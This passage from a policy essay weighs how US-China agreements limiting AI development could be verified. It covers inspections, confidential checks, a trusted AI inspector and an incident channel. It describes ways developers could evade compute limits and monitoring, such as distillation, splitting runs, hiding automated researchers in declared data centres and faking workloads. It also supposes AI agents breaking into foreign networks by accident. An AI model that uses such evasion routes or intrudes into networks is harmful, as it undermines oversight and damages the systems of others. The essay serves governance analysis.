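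Distillation may get around a limit on the size of training runs, because it can produce a strong model from a run small enough to be legal. The company that owns the model being distilled has a better chance of noticing, since it can look for suspicious accounts and patterns of questions. It can't do this with open-weight models, which a developer can query in private.

A developer could also split its work into many runs that each stay below the limit. A hundred small runs don't automatically add up to one large model, but they can test a hundred ideas or gradually improve an existing model. Checking each run separately against the limit wouldn't catch this, but receipts for every job would help because inspectors could look at the total.

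AI systems that do research may be the hardest to check. Suppose a company declares that a data centre answers customers' questions, but uses some of its chips to run thousands of automated researchers. The declared number and location of the chips would be correct, and the power draw might look normal. Choussat and Khoja propose that inspectors check how much computing power a company uses for its own purposes and audit the largest jobs. Scher suggests examining what the models are working on, and points out that people would object less to constant surveillance of AI systems than of human researchers. But the systems are easy to copy, and some may run on ordinary computers.

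This gap matters most for Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Limits on large training runs would be easier to check, but they would leave much of the research done by AI systems unrestricted.

### Would inspection give away too much?

Sceptics object that the better an inspection works, the more it reveals. To tell whether a company is using a forbidden training method, an inspector must learn something about its methods. The United States has more to lose from sharing them, so inspection might become another way for China to catch up. The military problem may be worse, because armed forces and intelligence agencies will want to use AI on secret work, and no government would readily let a rival's inspectors see it. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to show that a country is complying can threaten its security.

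Most researchers hope to solve this with confidential checks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would prove that a country is following the rules while protecting both countries' most important secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both governments have examined and trust, where software could check sensitive records and report only whether they comply with the rules. IFP describes a similar role for a trusted AI inspector, which would read a company's files, answer a narrow question such as whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Both governments would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the inspector. According to Choussat and Khoja, sceptics expect a determined state to fake workloads, extract secret keys from chips or even flip bits with a laser.

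Choussat and Khoja answer that the secrets are leaking anyway, so official inspectors would make little difference. This seems to understate the danger, because spies get only some of a company's secrets, and at some risk, whereas inspectors with access to all its code and messages would get them easily and legally. The argument is also an awkward one to make to Anthropic, which wants the government to stop the leaks.

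The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar obstacle when they tried to ban nuclear tests. Underground explosions could look like earthquakes on the instruments of the time, so the Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet territory, but Soviet leaders saw this as a cover for spying. In 1963 the two countries settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory. IFP cites Project Vela, the American research programme on detecting Soviet tests, as a model for government work on AI verification.

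Governments could narrow an AI agreement as they narrowed the 1963 test ban, by limiting only the largest data centres, which satellites can see. But such a limit would be harder to check than the test ban, because a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere can hardly be mistaken for anything else, while satellite images don't show whether a 45 MW data centre is training a dangerous model or answering everyday questions. A narrow agreement could also let dangerous work continue in whatever it leaves out. After the 1963 treaty, both countries moved their tests underground and kept improving their weapons.

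The simplest way for governments to protect secrets would be to check only that chips are switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort when inspectors can't establish what a data centre is doing. A halt is therefore easier to verify than a slowdown, at least for declared chips, although it would be far more expensive. IFP worries that without better technology, "pacing" might become a euphemism for pausing. But even MIRI's draft would leave some chips on so that people could keep using today's AI, and inspectors would still have to make sure those chips were doing nothing else.

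### How much checking each kind of agreement needs

A limit on the pace of development needs the strongest verification. Rules against particular uses of AI vary in how much they need. Inspectors could hardly confirm that humans make every military decision, since they would have to watch weapons and command systems at work. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of effort. Such a rule can still be worth having if each government wants to follow it anyway, as may be true of a ban on letting a computer start a nuclear war, since few leaders want that to happen.

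Governments can exchange testing practices with little formal verification, because each can try the other's tests on its own models. Chinese researchers can't be sure the Americans have shared their best tests, but they can still benefit from useful ones even if better ones exist. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation might start with technical details that are not sensitive, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

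The incident channel needs the least checking. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network by accident, Washington could call to say which computers they were using. Chinese engineers could check those details against their own records and block the agents, whether or not they believed it was an accident. Washington would have good reason to call, because it would not want Beijing to retaliate for an attack nobody had ordered.

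Distrust makes the channel more useful, since suspicious governments are more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares the channel to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. A government could use it to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, but the other side would still defend its network and would be slower to believe the next call. However, the channel can't reveal an accident that a government chooses to hide.
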